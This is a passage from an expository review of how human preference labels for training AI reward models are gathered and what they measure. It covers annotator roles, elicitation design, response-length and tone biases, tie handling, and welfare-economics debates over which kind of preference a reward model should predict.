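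On factual questions, a majority vote can be more reliable than any single annotator. If each annotator is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, as people without medical training might be about a subtle drug interaction, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Expertise therefore matters a great deal when annotators judge facts. The usual practice of collecting one label per pair also warrants caution, because a single label can't benefit from majority voting.

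One objection to the authority model is that the developers hire the annotators, write the questions and can throw away the answers, so it is hard to see how the annotators could have authority over them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then let those agencies constrain the government. So such an arrangement is possible, but an agency usually has legal protection, and a panel of annotators would need something similar before its verdicts bound anyone.

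### Which roles can be combined?

Annotators can't both extend the designers' judgment and be an authority on quality in their own right. Their authority depends on being independent of the designers, and screening them for agreement with the designers removes that independence.

Using comparisons to extend the designer's judgment also usually conflicts with using them as evidence, because annotators would have to follow two standards at once. The exception is when the designer's own aim is to find out the truth, or what the community thinks. She then extends her judgment best by choosing annotators who are good at finding that out, even if they often disagree with her.

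Evidence and authority are easier to reconcile. Borrowing a comparison with juries from the philosopher David Estlund, Coyne argues that we have reason to accept a verdict both because jurors tend to get the facts right and because the court chose them at random. Even so, a representative may feel torn between voting for what is true and voting for what the people she represents want.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as mainly extension and Anthropic's 2022 project as mainly evidence, but finds features in each that work against its main purpose. OpenAI asked candidates how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, suggesting it also wanted knowledge its researchers lacked. Anthropic discussed hard cases with workers on Slack, which mixed the researchers' views into what was supposed to be independent evidence. It is also unclear what Anthropic's labels are evidence of.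 The workers were all in the United States and were not a representative sample of any population, and since each interpreted "helpful" for herself, they may not have been judging the same thing.

Vague instructions make such confusion more likely. InstructGPT's contractors had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that they couldn't have known whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own sense of these words. This criticism is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, whose instructions define each word at length, but the definitions leave gaps. For example, annotators must not favor "bad real-world advice", but someone still has to decide which advice is bad.

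Coyne's most serious worry is that a company could seem less responsible than it is for harm its chatbot causes. The company could advertise that experts or the public decided how the chatbot behaves, while quietly removing annotators who disagreed with its staff.

Coyne recommends dividing the annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each. Judging whether a dose is correct takes evidence from people who know, and judging whether song lyrics are offensive takes evidence about a community. A company may itself decide whether its chatbot should sound excited or neutral. Coyne treats the choice between having a chatbot say who won the 2020 US election and having it decline to answer as a matter for authority. That is debatable, because a representative panel could vote to have the chatbot withhold a plain fact. The developer must still decide how much each answer counts when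 they conflict, and Coyne accepts that any of the same three roles could be used for that decision.

### Survey research and content moderation

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that this kind of training is part survey research and part content moderation. Developers collect people's judgments and combine them, as in a survey. The result determines which outputs a model will produce and which it will suppress, much as moderators decide what may appear on a platform.

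The two practices treat annotators differently. A survey researcher who wants to know what Canadians think of a joke must first define the population she is studying, and she can't drop respondents because they found the joke funny. A moderator who applies a platform's policy on hateful jokes is supposed to reach the same verdict as other moderators, and her employer may retrain her if she doesn't. The 75% agreement test makes sense for moderators, but using it to select survey respondents would bias the results.

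D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of survey standards. Developers often leave unclear which population the annotators represent, whether the questions measure what they are meant to measure, and how to interpret the combined answers. As a form of content moderation, preference training is hard to scrutinize because its rules are embedded in the model, whereas a platform can publish its rules and point to the one a post has broken. D'Alonzo and colleagues also read OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and conclude that the company doesn't disclose enough for outsiders to judge whether its models respect different people's values.

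These criticisms don't imply that developers should always aim for a better survey. A company that openly enforces its own policy doesn't need a representative sample, but it must say that its labels record that policy, because the term "human preferences" suggests otherwise.

### When principles conflict

No rubric settles every case. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare annotators to judges, who must use discretion when legal principles conflict or don't apply. To measure this discretion, they took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and pairs of responses from two public safety datasets. For each pair and each principle, GPT-4o decided which response followed the principle better, or that neither did. The principles then fell into one of three patterns:

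- *consensus*, when at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other
- *conflict*, when two principles favor different responses
- *indifference*, when no principle favors either

Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. Where there was a consensus among them, the human labels went against it 28.9% of the time in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Random labels would have gone against it half the time. Buyl and colleagues describe labels that go against a consensus as arbitrary.

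"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for choices that oppose the consensus. The annotators never saw these principles, which the researchers took from a later project. A consensus can also rest on a single principle, if GPT-4o finds no difference between the responses on the other 20. If one response is more helpful and GPT-4o finds no other difference, an annotator who rejects that response because she detects a subtle harm in it will count as arbitrary, although she did what Anthropic asked. GPT-4o can also misjudge whether a response follows a principle. When it chose between the responses directly, it opposed the consensus less than 1% of the time, but this is weak evidence that its judgments are accurate, because the consensus came from those same judgments.

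The conflicts are more informative because they show what annotators put first. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle c a weight w(c) and fitted the weights to the labels with

P(label sides with c over c′) = σ(w(c) − w(c′))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to principles instead of responses. In the HH-RLHF labels, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the greatest weight, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech had the least. This order makes sense for people who were looking for harm, and it suggests that their labels largely followed the task, even though many individual labels departed from the consensus.

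PKU-SafeRLHF also has separate labels for helpfulness, safety and overall preference, which allows a rare check on whether judgments of a single quality match overall preference. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by their weights in each set of labels and counted how many pairs of principles changed order between rankings. The order differed for 25.6% of pairs between overall preference and helpfulness, and for 32.1% between overall preference and safety. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50%. Neither helpfulness nor safety alone therefore reproduced annotators' overall preference, although helpfulness came somewhat closer.

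Reward models trained on the HH-RLHF labels ordered the principles much as the annotators had. The two that the team trained reversed 14% and 21% of pairs of principles. When the language models trained with those reward models were asked to compare responses, they reversed 71% and 44% of pairs, about as many as before training. The test measured how the language models judged responses, and training may have changed their writing more than their judgments.

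### When an AI system applies the standard

Developers can also replace the human annotator with a language model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and the language model uses them to decide which of two responses is better. The reward model then learns from these choices as it would from a person's. Coyne notes that early studies found AI-generated labels about as effective as human ones and much cheaper.

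The resulting dataset contains no human preferences between the paired responses. The people who wrote the principles had views about kinds of behavior, but they may never have read a given pair, and they might dislike the result if they did. For example, someone can support the principle that a chatbot should refer medical questions to a doctor and still be glad that a chatbot told a choking man's wife what to do.

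The score gaps also mean something different. In the original method, as Anthropic described it, the model draws one principle from the list for each comparison. Suppose three of four equally likely principles favor response A, the fourth favors B, and the model always follows the principle it draws. It will pick A 75% of the time, so the reward model will score A about 1.1 higher than B. The gap would be the same whether the fourth principle concerned a trivial matter of tone or a danger to someone's life.

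On Coyne's analysis, choosing the principles extends the designers' judgment, while applying them relies on what the model learned from its training text about the meaning of words like "cruel". In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles, so the model extends the group's judgment instead of the company's. The group's authority covers the principles, but it is less clear that it covers each verdict the model derives from them.

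Those verdicts can differ from people's. Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024, without any extra training. On HH-RLHF, the models ordered between 35% and 53% of pairs of principles differently from the human labels. All three generally gave high priority to supporting democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views. Newer models may behave differently, but writing the principles down doesn't by itself determine how an AI system will balance them.

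### When style decides the verdict

Human annotators can also depart from a standard they are trying to apply. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it said there was no clear answer and listed several possibilities. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Its researchers suspected that the contractors had come to reward hedging, and that the reward model had learned to do the same. They didn't test this explanation, but it shows how an annotator following an instruction can end up rewarding the outward sign of a quality even when the quality is missing.

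Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested a similar effect in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They had language models write answers in a more or less assertive style and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The workers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers. This is good evidence against taking accuracy labels at face value, because tone affected what the workers reported even though they were asked specifically about errors. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

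Length has a strong effect on what reward models learn. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), trained language models with a reward for length alone and reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary reward models. However, an AI judge measured that improvement, and AI judges often favor longer answers too. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts its win rates for length for this reason.

Annotators are sometimes right to prefer longer answers, because a complete answer often needs more words than an incomplete one. The rubric for *Safe RLHF-V* gives a helpfulness score of 0 to responses that lack depth and detail, so annotators who follow it will favor longer responses because the developer asked them to. The preference is a bias only when the extra length adds nothing of value under the standard being applied.

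*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a label can reflect the rater's state as well as the two outputs. Under the same instructions, someone who has spent the morning reading descriptions of violence may judge the next reply more harshly, or barely react to it.

Comparing annotators with each other won't reveal these problems if the same confident tone misleads them all. Specialists can find the errors in a sample of answers about medicine or law, and a developer can then check whether annotators preferred the answers with fewer errors. For a question such as whether a joke is in good taste, the developer would first have to decide whose judgment counts as correct.

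## How does the way of asking change what is learned?

Suppose a developer wants annotators to reward accuracy but finds that they have been rewarding a confident tone. She could hire other annotators or correct the labels afterward, but it is often cheaper to change the elicitation design, meaning the wording, response format, instructions, training and setting she uses to collect comparisons. This only helps if the design affects what people pick, in which case the labels she already has also depend on how she asked for them.

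### A number, a lesson and a question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with the delivery game described earlier, in which participants know what the van gains or loses at each step. The researchers tried to get people to judge driving segments by a specific quantity, usually partial return (the rewards within the segment) or regret (how far the driving fell short of the best possible).

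In the first experiment, 39 participants saw the partial return displayed next to each segment, 43 saw the regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the displayed quantity, and all three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?"

In the second, each group had 10 people. Two groups learned to calculate one of the quantities, practiced with feedback, and then labeled 50 pairs, while a control group had no such lesson. In the third, with nine people per group, only the question changed:

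- control group: "Which path do you prefer?"
- partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Two follow-ups had 10 people per group. In the first, participants learned the rule in the delivery game but labeled segments from another game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth. The second added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could turn out badly. One group in the second follow-up answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", a wording meant to make people judge by the change in expected return.

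The researchers checked whether each group's picks fit the intended formula better than the control group's did. They then fitted reward functions to the picks and counted how often these led to near-optimal driving, meaning at least 90% of the way from random driving to the best possible.

| What changed | Intended basis | Did picks move towards it? | Learned rewards compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
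| Number on screen | Partial return | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Number on screen | Regret | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | No | Better |
| Question | Partial return | Yes (p < 0.05) | Better |
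| Question | Regret | Slightly, not significant | Better |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | Slightly, not significant | Better |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

Displaying the number worked for both quantities, but a developer can do this only if she already knows the rewards she is trying to learn. People also don't always follow the number. In a robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each segment's total reward above the animation, as a tiebreaker for unclear cases. In the kind of comparison the paper illustrates, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

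Training people to use partial return made their picks fit the formula better, but the rewards learned from those picks were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limitation described earlier, that even picks that follow partial return closely may not contain enough information to determine the rewards. They write in their conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards, but their results table marks this case as worse. So a developer can't assume labels that fit her formula better are more useful.

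Training in regret did not transfer to the spaceship game. Participants trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in partial return, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game tired them out. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's picks already fit regret better than the partial return group's picks fit partial return after training. The learned rewards improved anyway, which is hard to explain if the picks hadn't moved towards regret.

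Changing the question had smaller effects. The researchers tested three new wordings in four tests, trying "better decision-making" once with tunnels and once without. Only "better immediate outcomes" produced a significant shift in the intended direction. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly shifted choices towards regret, which was not its purpose. Developers can't be sure how people will interpret a new wording, so they have to test it.

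The groups of nine or ten people are too small to support firm conclusions. The significance tests compare individual labels, and each person supplied up to 50, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. The researchers judged the learned rewards from graphs, without a significance test. The training experiments changed both the question and the lesson, so we can't tell how much effect the lesson had by itself.

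A still smaller survey suggests that wording affects ratings of text. Ghafouri and colleagues asked 15 people to rate the harmfulness of paired prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. The average rating differed by 17.7 points out of 100 across two pairs, and the difference was significant for one of them.

### When people know they are training an AI

Annotators usually know that their answers will train an AI system. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether this knowledge changes what people choose. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down offers they consider unfair.

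Each participant responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The offers ranged from $1 to $6. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid the participant 5% of what they had earned in it, so rejecting a $2 offer could cost them ten cents.

The researchers told 110 people that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam as a reminder. The other 103 heard nothing about training. The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less (p = 0.01), but the groups didn't differ on higher offers.

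These people may have been trying to secure better offers for themselves later. A second experiment therefore added a group of 107 people whose answers would train an AI that only others would face. This group rejected more low offers than the 101 people in the control group (p < 0.001), as did the 127 people who expected to face the AI themselves. The two training groups didn't differ significantly. Participants were apparently willing to give up money to make an AI treat strangers fairly.

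The change can also outlast the training. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which covers five experiments, people who had trained an AI still behaved differently when they played again, after learning that their answers would no longer train anything.

This is stronger evidence than the small driving studies, because each group had about 100 people or more. But the cause is less certain than the effect, because the webcam picture may have made people feel watched, which often makes people behave more fairly. The stakes were also tiny, and participants didn't know how the AI would learn from their answers.

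The results are a problem for reading labels as ordinary choices. Suppose someone accepts $2 in the control group but would reject it in a training group. A reward model fitted to her rejections would wrongly predict that she turns down $2 in everyday life. On Hausman's account, her two choices needn't conflict, because she believes that rejecting the offer in the training group also teaches an AI to be fair, while in the control group it only costs her money.

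A label can therefore express a wish about how AI systems should behave. Someone who likes hearing that her business plan is brilliant might still pick the critical response because she doesn't want chatbots to flatter everyone. This could make her label more useful for deciding how a chatbot should treat the public, but less useful for predicting what she would choose for herself. The experiments involved money rather than text, so we don't know how often annotators do this.

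### One response at a time or two together

In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee described cases in which people rank two things differently depending on whether they see them together or separately. One example used two secondhand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the intact one offered more. Hsee argued that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect.

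A reader can judge a response's tone without seeing another response, just as people could judge the cover in Hsee's dictionary study. A missing warning, like the number of entries, is harder to judge without a comparison. Someone who sees only a response praising a business plan may not realize that there was a flaw to mention. If Hsee's explanation carries over, rating responses one at a time should favor pleasant answers, and comparing them should favor complete ones.

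Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment from people for 500 pairs of responses. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7 in one task, and in the other they picked the better of two responses or called them equal. When the researchers converted the ratings into rankings, the two methods gave the same result for only 41% of pairs. For 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and for the remaining 14% they produced opposite winners.

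The format may not be the main reason for these mismatches, since people also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator's comparisons matched the majority view of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called the pair equal. Ratings and comparisons match about 63% of the time under the same scoring, so ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of the mismatch.

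Some annotators gave different reasons in the two tasks. In one example, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People who rated the responses separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which dense responses get higher ratings, so it is unclear which qualities each format favors.

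Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons to see how the format affects training. They had too few human judgments, so they used about 71,000 from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses from a small language model, and human judges compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model. Responses selected with the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the rating-trained model and 33.9% for random selection.

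When people rated the responses instead of comparing them, the comparison-trained model lost this advantage. It improved on random choice by 4.3 points, and the rating-trained model improved by 5. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may overestimate how much that format helps.

More recent work suggests that even large differences between formats can have little effect on the trained model. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges score 15,406 responses in five formats, including accept or reject, a 1-to-5 scale, a 0-to-100 scale, and comparisons. With accept or reject, at least two responses tied for the top score on more than three quarters of the prompts. On the 100-point scale, the judges mostly used multiples of five, so it distinguished responses only about as well as 7 to 12 equally used levels would.

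Comparisons had a different problem, because the order of the responses could affect a judge's answer. When the researchers showed a judge the same response twice, the only sensible answer was a tie. Two of the three judges gave that answer at least 95% of the time, but the third did so only 42% of the time and tended to favor the first copy. A developer can reduce such errors by showing each pair in both orders.

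Gondara and colleagues then used one judge's scores to select training examples and fine-tuned 66 language models. When they kept the top tenth, the selections from two formats shared on average only 2% of their combined examples, barely more than two random selections would. Yet no format produced detectably better models than the others. The experiment could have missed differences of a few percentage points, and the judges were AI systems, so it doesn't show that format is unimportant when people judge.

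Some developers ask for both scores and comparisons. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes an evaluation in which annotators first score each response from 1 to 5, then say which is better and whether it is "slightly" or "much" better. Scoring first makes annotators consider each response separately, but they may then choose whichever they scored higher to be consistent.

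### What a tie button adds

When annotators must pick a winner, the data doesn't show when they saw no difference. Such cases may be common, since people rated 31% of the pairs as equal in Bansal and colleagues' comparison task.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, a threshold α makes each response less likely to win, and the remaining probability goes to ties:

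P(A wins) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − α)

P(B wins) = σ(r(B) − r(A) − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Suppose A scores 1.1 higher than B and α is 1. The annotator then picks A 52% of the time, picks B 11% of the time, and calls a tie 37% of the time. If she had no tie button and split the ties evenly, A would win 71% of the time, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would estimate the score difference as 0.89.

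Now suppose the form has a tie button, but the developer discards the ties before training, as Bansal and colleagues did. A wins 83% of the remaining comparisons, and the estimated difference rises to 1.57. Discarding ties therefore overstates the preference, whereas forcing a choice understates it.

The Davidson model, from 1970, instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. This leaves the odds of A against B the same as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so discarding ties does no harm and the estimate stays at 1.1. A developer therefore needs to know how annotators use the button before deciding what to do with the ties.

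*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that reward models get the strength of preferences wrong when annotators can't report ties. Its evidence comes from simulated ties, and it assumes that annotators choose at random when they are forced to break a tie. That assumption won't hold if they tend to pick the longer response.

A tie can mean that two responses are equally good, that the annotator can't tell which is better, or that she has no opinion. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave people a separate "can't tell" option and left those answers out. They counted "no preference" as half a pick for each segment, which pulls the two scores together. That makes sense if the segments really are equally good, but not if the annotator couldn't follow what happened in them. A tie button also gives a tired annotator an easy way to skip a hard comparison.

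### Time to think and facts to check

An annotator who has more time may rely less on her first reaction, but there is little direct evidence for this. The closest evidence is in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), which reports three more experiments with the ultimatum game. This time participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. Some would make those proposals themselves. They still rejected unfair offers, although accepting them would have earned them more immediately and, by teaching the AI to accept low offers, more in the later session.

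Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. But someone could think carefully and decide that fairness is worth the money. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign annotators to answer immediately or after a minute's thought, then check whether those who waited picked flattering responses less often.

Extra time won't help an annotator who lacks the facts. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators see reference notes next to the responses so that they don't have to rely on intuition. They score each response for factual grounding, safety and format before comparing responses side by side. This should make errors easier to notice, but the paper doesn't test whether it changes the annotators' choices. Annotators also see an analysis of what the user wanted, written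 by the language model being trained. If the model misunderstood the user, its analysis may lead annotators to prefer responses with the same misunderstanding.

Dandekar and colleagues, who found that a crash video affected how people judged driving, recommend telling annotators about the system's known limitations and showing them examples of its current behavior. They warn that a developer could manipulate annotators by choosing examples that hide the system's failures, so the examples should show its typical behavior.

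### Four questions about one business plan

In the running example, response A praises a business plan and response B points out a costly flaw. The annotator enjoys A more but thinks B is better. A developer could ask her:

1. "Without stopping to think, which response appeals to you more?" She answers A, which reports a momentary urge.
2. "Which response would be more useful to someone about to invest their savings in this plan?" She answers B, an evaluative judgment by a standard that the question supplies.
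3. "How strongly do you feel about the difference, from 0 to 10?" She answers 3, because it isn't her money. This reports felt intensity.
4. "If you asked about ten plans of your own, how often would you choose the kind of response that looks for flaws?" She answers seven times, which is her estimate of her own choice disposition.

All four answers can be honest. A reward model trained on the first will favor praise, while one trained on the second will favor criticism of flawed plans. The developer can't tell from the third which response she prefers. The fourth corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85 in favor of B. But people often predict their own behavior badly, so observing what she chooses for ten real plans would be better.

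The table lists which reading each design choice is likely to favor and how good the evidence is.

| Design choice | Reading it favors | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Display a number | Evaluative judgment by the displayed measure | Good in one driving game, with about 40 people per group; volunteers in a robotics study often went against the number |
| Train annotators in a rule | Evaluative judgment by that rule | Moderate: clear shifts in groups of 10, but one rule didn't transfer to a new game and one led to worse rewards |
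| Change the question | Whichever attitude the question names | Weak: groups of 9 or 10, and only one of four intended shifts was significant |
| Tell people that they are training an AI | Evaluative judgment of how AI should behave | Good for a bargaining game, with about 100 people or more per group; untested for comparisons of text |
| Rate one response at a time | Evaluative judgment, based on qualities that are easy to assess alone | Moderate that ratings and comparisons differ; weak on which qualities each favors |
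| Compare two responses | Choice disposition when both options are visible | Same evidence as for ratings |
| Offer "tie" and "can't tell" | Choice disposition, with fewer forced picks from people who have no preference | Mathematical arguments and simulations; little evidence from people |
| Give time to reflect | Evaluative judgment over momentary urge | Very weak: no direct test |
| Provide facts to check | Evaluative judgment of accuracy | Weak: developers do it, but its effect on picks is untested |

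## Which concept should a reward model be trained to predict?

A developer who knows how to steer annotators towards one attitude or another still has to decide which attitude to train a chatbot towards. Experiments can show what a label records, but not which attitude she should choose. Few AI researchers address that question directly. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Most of the papers never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

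Welfare economists have argued for decades about whether a policy should give people what they choose, what they would choose if they knew more, or what makes them happy. A reward model could be trained to predict any of these three.

### What people actually choose

The simplest target is the choice people make. On this view, if users choose the answer that praises their business plans, the reward model should score praise highly, and the developer should not overrule them. The economist Sugden defends this kind of deference in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. He objects to the assumption that people's preferences deserve respect only when they are consistent and well reasoned. He argues that human minds don't work towards that kind of consistency, and that theorists who dismiss every departure from it as an error overrate their own specialty.

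Sugden compares the value of choice to the value of a pension. A thirty-year-old choosing a pension plan wants a larger pension. She doesn't have to decide now whether to spend it on a cruise, nursing care or finding homes for stray dogs, and her financial adviser doesn't need a view about which would be best for her. Sugden thinks people can see in the same way that having more opportunities is in their interest, whatever they later do with them.

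The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that welfare, meaning the kinds of lives people are able to have, matters most. Sugden answers that a moral observer or a benevolent planner would see it this way, but he is addressing citizens who want to know what institutions can do for them, and they needn't first agree on what a good life is. *Taking psychology seriously* supports the direction of Sugden's proposal but uses a psychological theory of self-determination to argue that it still takes too little from psychology.

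Sugden's argument is about people who choose for themselves, though, and an annotator picks responses for strangers. Training on a user's past clicks doesn't give her more opportunities either. If the training makes praise almost certain, she has fewer options on the day she wants criticism. So the argument supports letting users set a chatbot's tone, or choose between two answers, more than training it on a crowd's picks. Developers still need a default for people who set nothing, and similar users' choices are useful evidence for that, but they don't have the authority of a person's own decision.

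### What people would choose if they knew more

An annotator may pick an answer only because she believes its false figures. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* distinguishes such actual preferences from *informed preferences*, the ones a person would have if she had all the relevant information. A reward model trained to predict informed preferences would not score an answer higher because of errors that annotators missed.

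Many behavioral economists also correct for lapses of attention, reasoning and self-control. They treat inconsistent decisions as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without those lapses, and judge policies by how well they satisfy the corrected preferences. Hausman calls this *preference purification*. The idea is attractive for a developer worried about flattery.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that there is always a pure preference to find. They describe an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and then asked to sell it back wanted $7.12. Owning a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the results don't show whether the second price is too high or the first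 too low.

Infante and colleagues also imagine a man called Joe who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is nearer the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this doesn't tell him how to weigh health against enjoyment. If his reasons leave the question open, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is nearer the front, as Joe does. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, with complete and consistent preferences, inside a shell of faulty human psychology. Economists have given no psychological account of how such an agent would reason.

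Hausman replied that his view differs from that of the behavioral economists being criticized, and in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept that he doesn't fully endorse their approach. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, nobody needs to believe in a hidden reasoner. This answers the psychological complaint, but it doesn't help much with the mug, because a student could become consistent by valuing it at either $3.12 or $7.12 in both situations.

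Thoma suggests starting from what a person fundamentally cares about now and asking what she would prefer after ideal, well-informed reasoning. Sugden replies that what people care about may depend on the moment as much as their choices do.

Both sides accept some corrections. Infante and colleagues give the example of households that pay too much because energy tariffs are confusing. The energy is the same from every supplier, so we can safely assume that people would rather pay less. Sugden discusses Norma, who picks a yellow box because she misremembers that it holds bananas. It holds pears, and if she had looked inside, she would have picked the red box of apples. He allows that correcting such a choice may be unobjectionable.

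Sugden is less happy with a study of compound interest. People who don't understand compound interest may value "$100 becomes $200 in ten years" differently from "$100 earns 7.2% a year for ten years", although the two are nearly identical. The researchers treated the value given to the first description as correct. Sugden objects that the descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct than the other. The researchers have a point, since the payout is what people can spend. But sometimes neither description has that advantage. For example, people look more favorably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, and both figures are true.

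Informed preferences are therefore a good target when an annotator is mistaken about a fact. They are much less definite when she knows the facts but her answer depends on which ones she is thinking about.

### How people feel afterwards

A developer could ignore what people pick and ask how the answer turned out for them. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, proposed measuring how good or bad each moment is and defined a person's objective happiness as the average:

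objective happiness = (sum of the quality of each moment) / (number of moments)

Suppose a user receives praise for a flawed business plan. She feels 8 out of 10 for an hour, then 3 for the next nine hours as the flaw becomes obvious, for an average of 3.5. If she had heard about the flaw first, she might have felt 3 for an hour and 6 for the next nine, for an average of 5.7. A thumbs-up in the first hour would favor the praise, even though she would feel better on average after the criticism.

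The main argument for this target is that people are bad at predicting their own feelings. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) points out that people underestimate how much they will get used to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Choices based on those predictions reflect the same errors, while a record of experience might avoid them.

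Hausman argues in *Hedonism and welfare economics* (2010) that economists should not give up preference satisfaction as their measure of welfare, because happiness is too ambiguous and the objections to equating it with welfare are too serious. A patient may want to know her diagnosis even though it will make her miserable for months. A chatbot that withheld it could make her happier on average but would still wrong her.

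Kahneman later changed his mind, saying in a 2018 interview that it is more important for people to be satisfied with their lives as they remember them. A developer who agrees could ask users for ratings weeks later instead of tracking their moods. But people's judgments of their lives also shift with whatever has their attention, so Infante and colleagues warn against assuming that happiness reports avoid the problems that choices have. It would also be hard to tell which of the model's answers over a month had made someone content. Later ratings are more useful as a check on first reactions, as in the four-week study by Kirk's team, than as the quantity to maximize.

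### What people judge to be better on reflection

A fourth target is the annotator's belief about which response is better, formed after she has had time to think and check facts. In the running example, she enjoys the praise but believes the criticism is the better answer. People who ask for advice usually want the adviser's judgment of their plan and care less about what the adviser enjoyed reading. Other people can also examine the reasons for a judgment, whereas nobody can refute an annotator who says she just likes response A.

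Infante and colleagues retell a story that shows both the appeal of reflection and its limits. The statistician L. J. Savage considered two imaginary choices:

1. $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
2. an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million

Like many people, he took the certain money in the first choice and the bigger prize in the second, which broke a rule of his own theory of rational decision. So he pictured both choices as lotteries with 100 tickets. In each, 89 tickets pay the same whichever option he takes, and the other 11 offer the same choice both times. He decided his second answer had been a mistake and changed it, though he admitted the original pair still attracted him.

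Unlike a momentary urge, Savage's change to his second answer had a reason he could explain to others. But that reason showed only that his two answers should be consistent, and changing the first would have achieved this equally well. Reflection can reveal a conflict without showing how to resolve it, and two careful annotators may resolve the same conflict in opposite ways.

This problem is smaller when the annotator can resolve the question with an outside source, such as a pharmacology reference, than when she has to weigh a response's candor against its kindness. In the second case, the developer must still decide whose judgment should count, because the target doesn't specify it.

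### What the system's job requires

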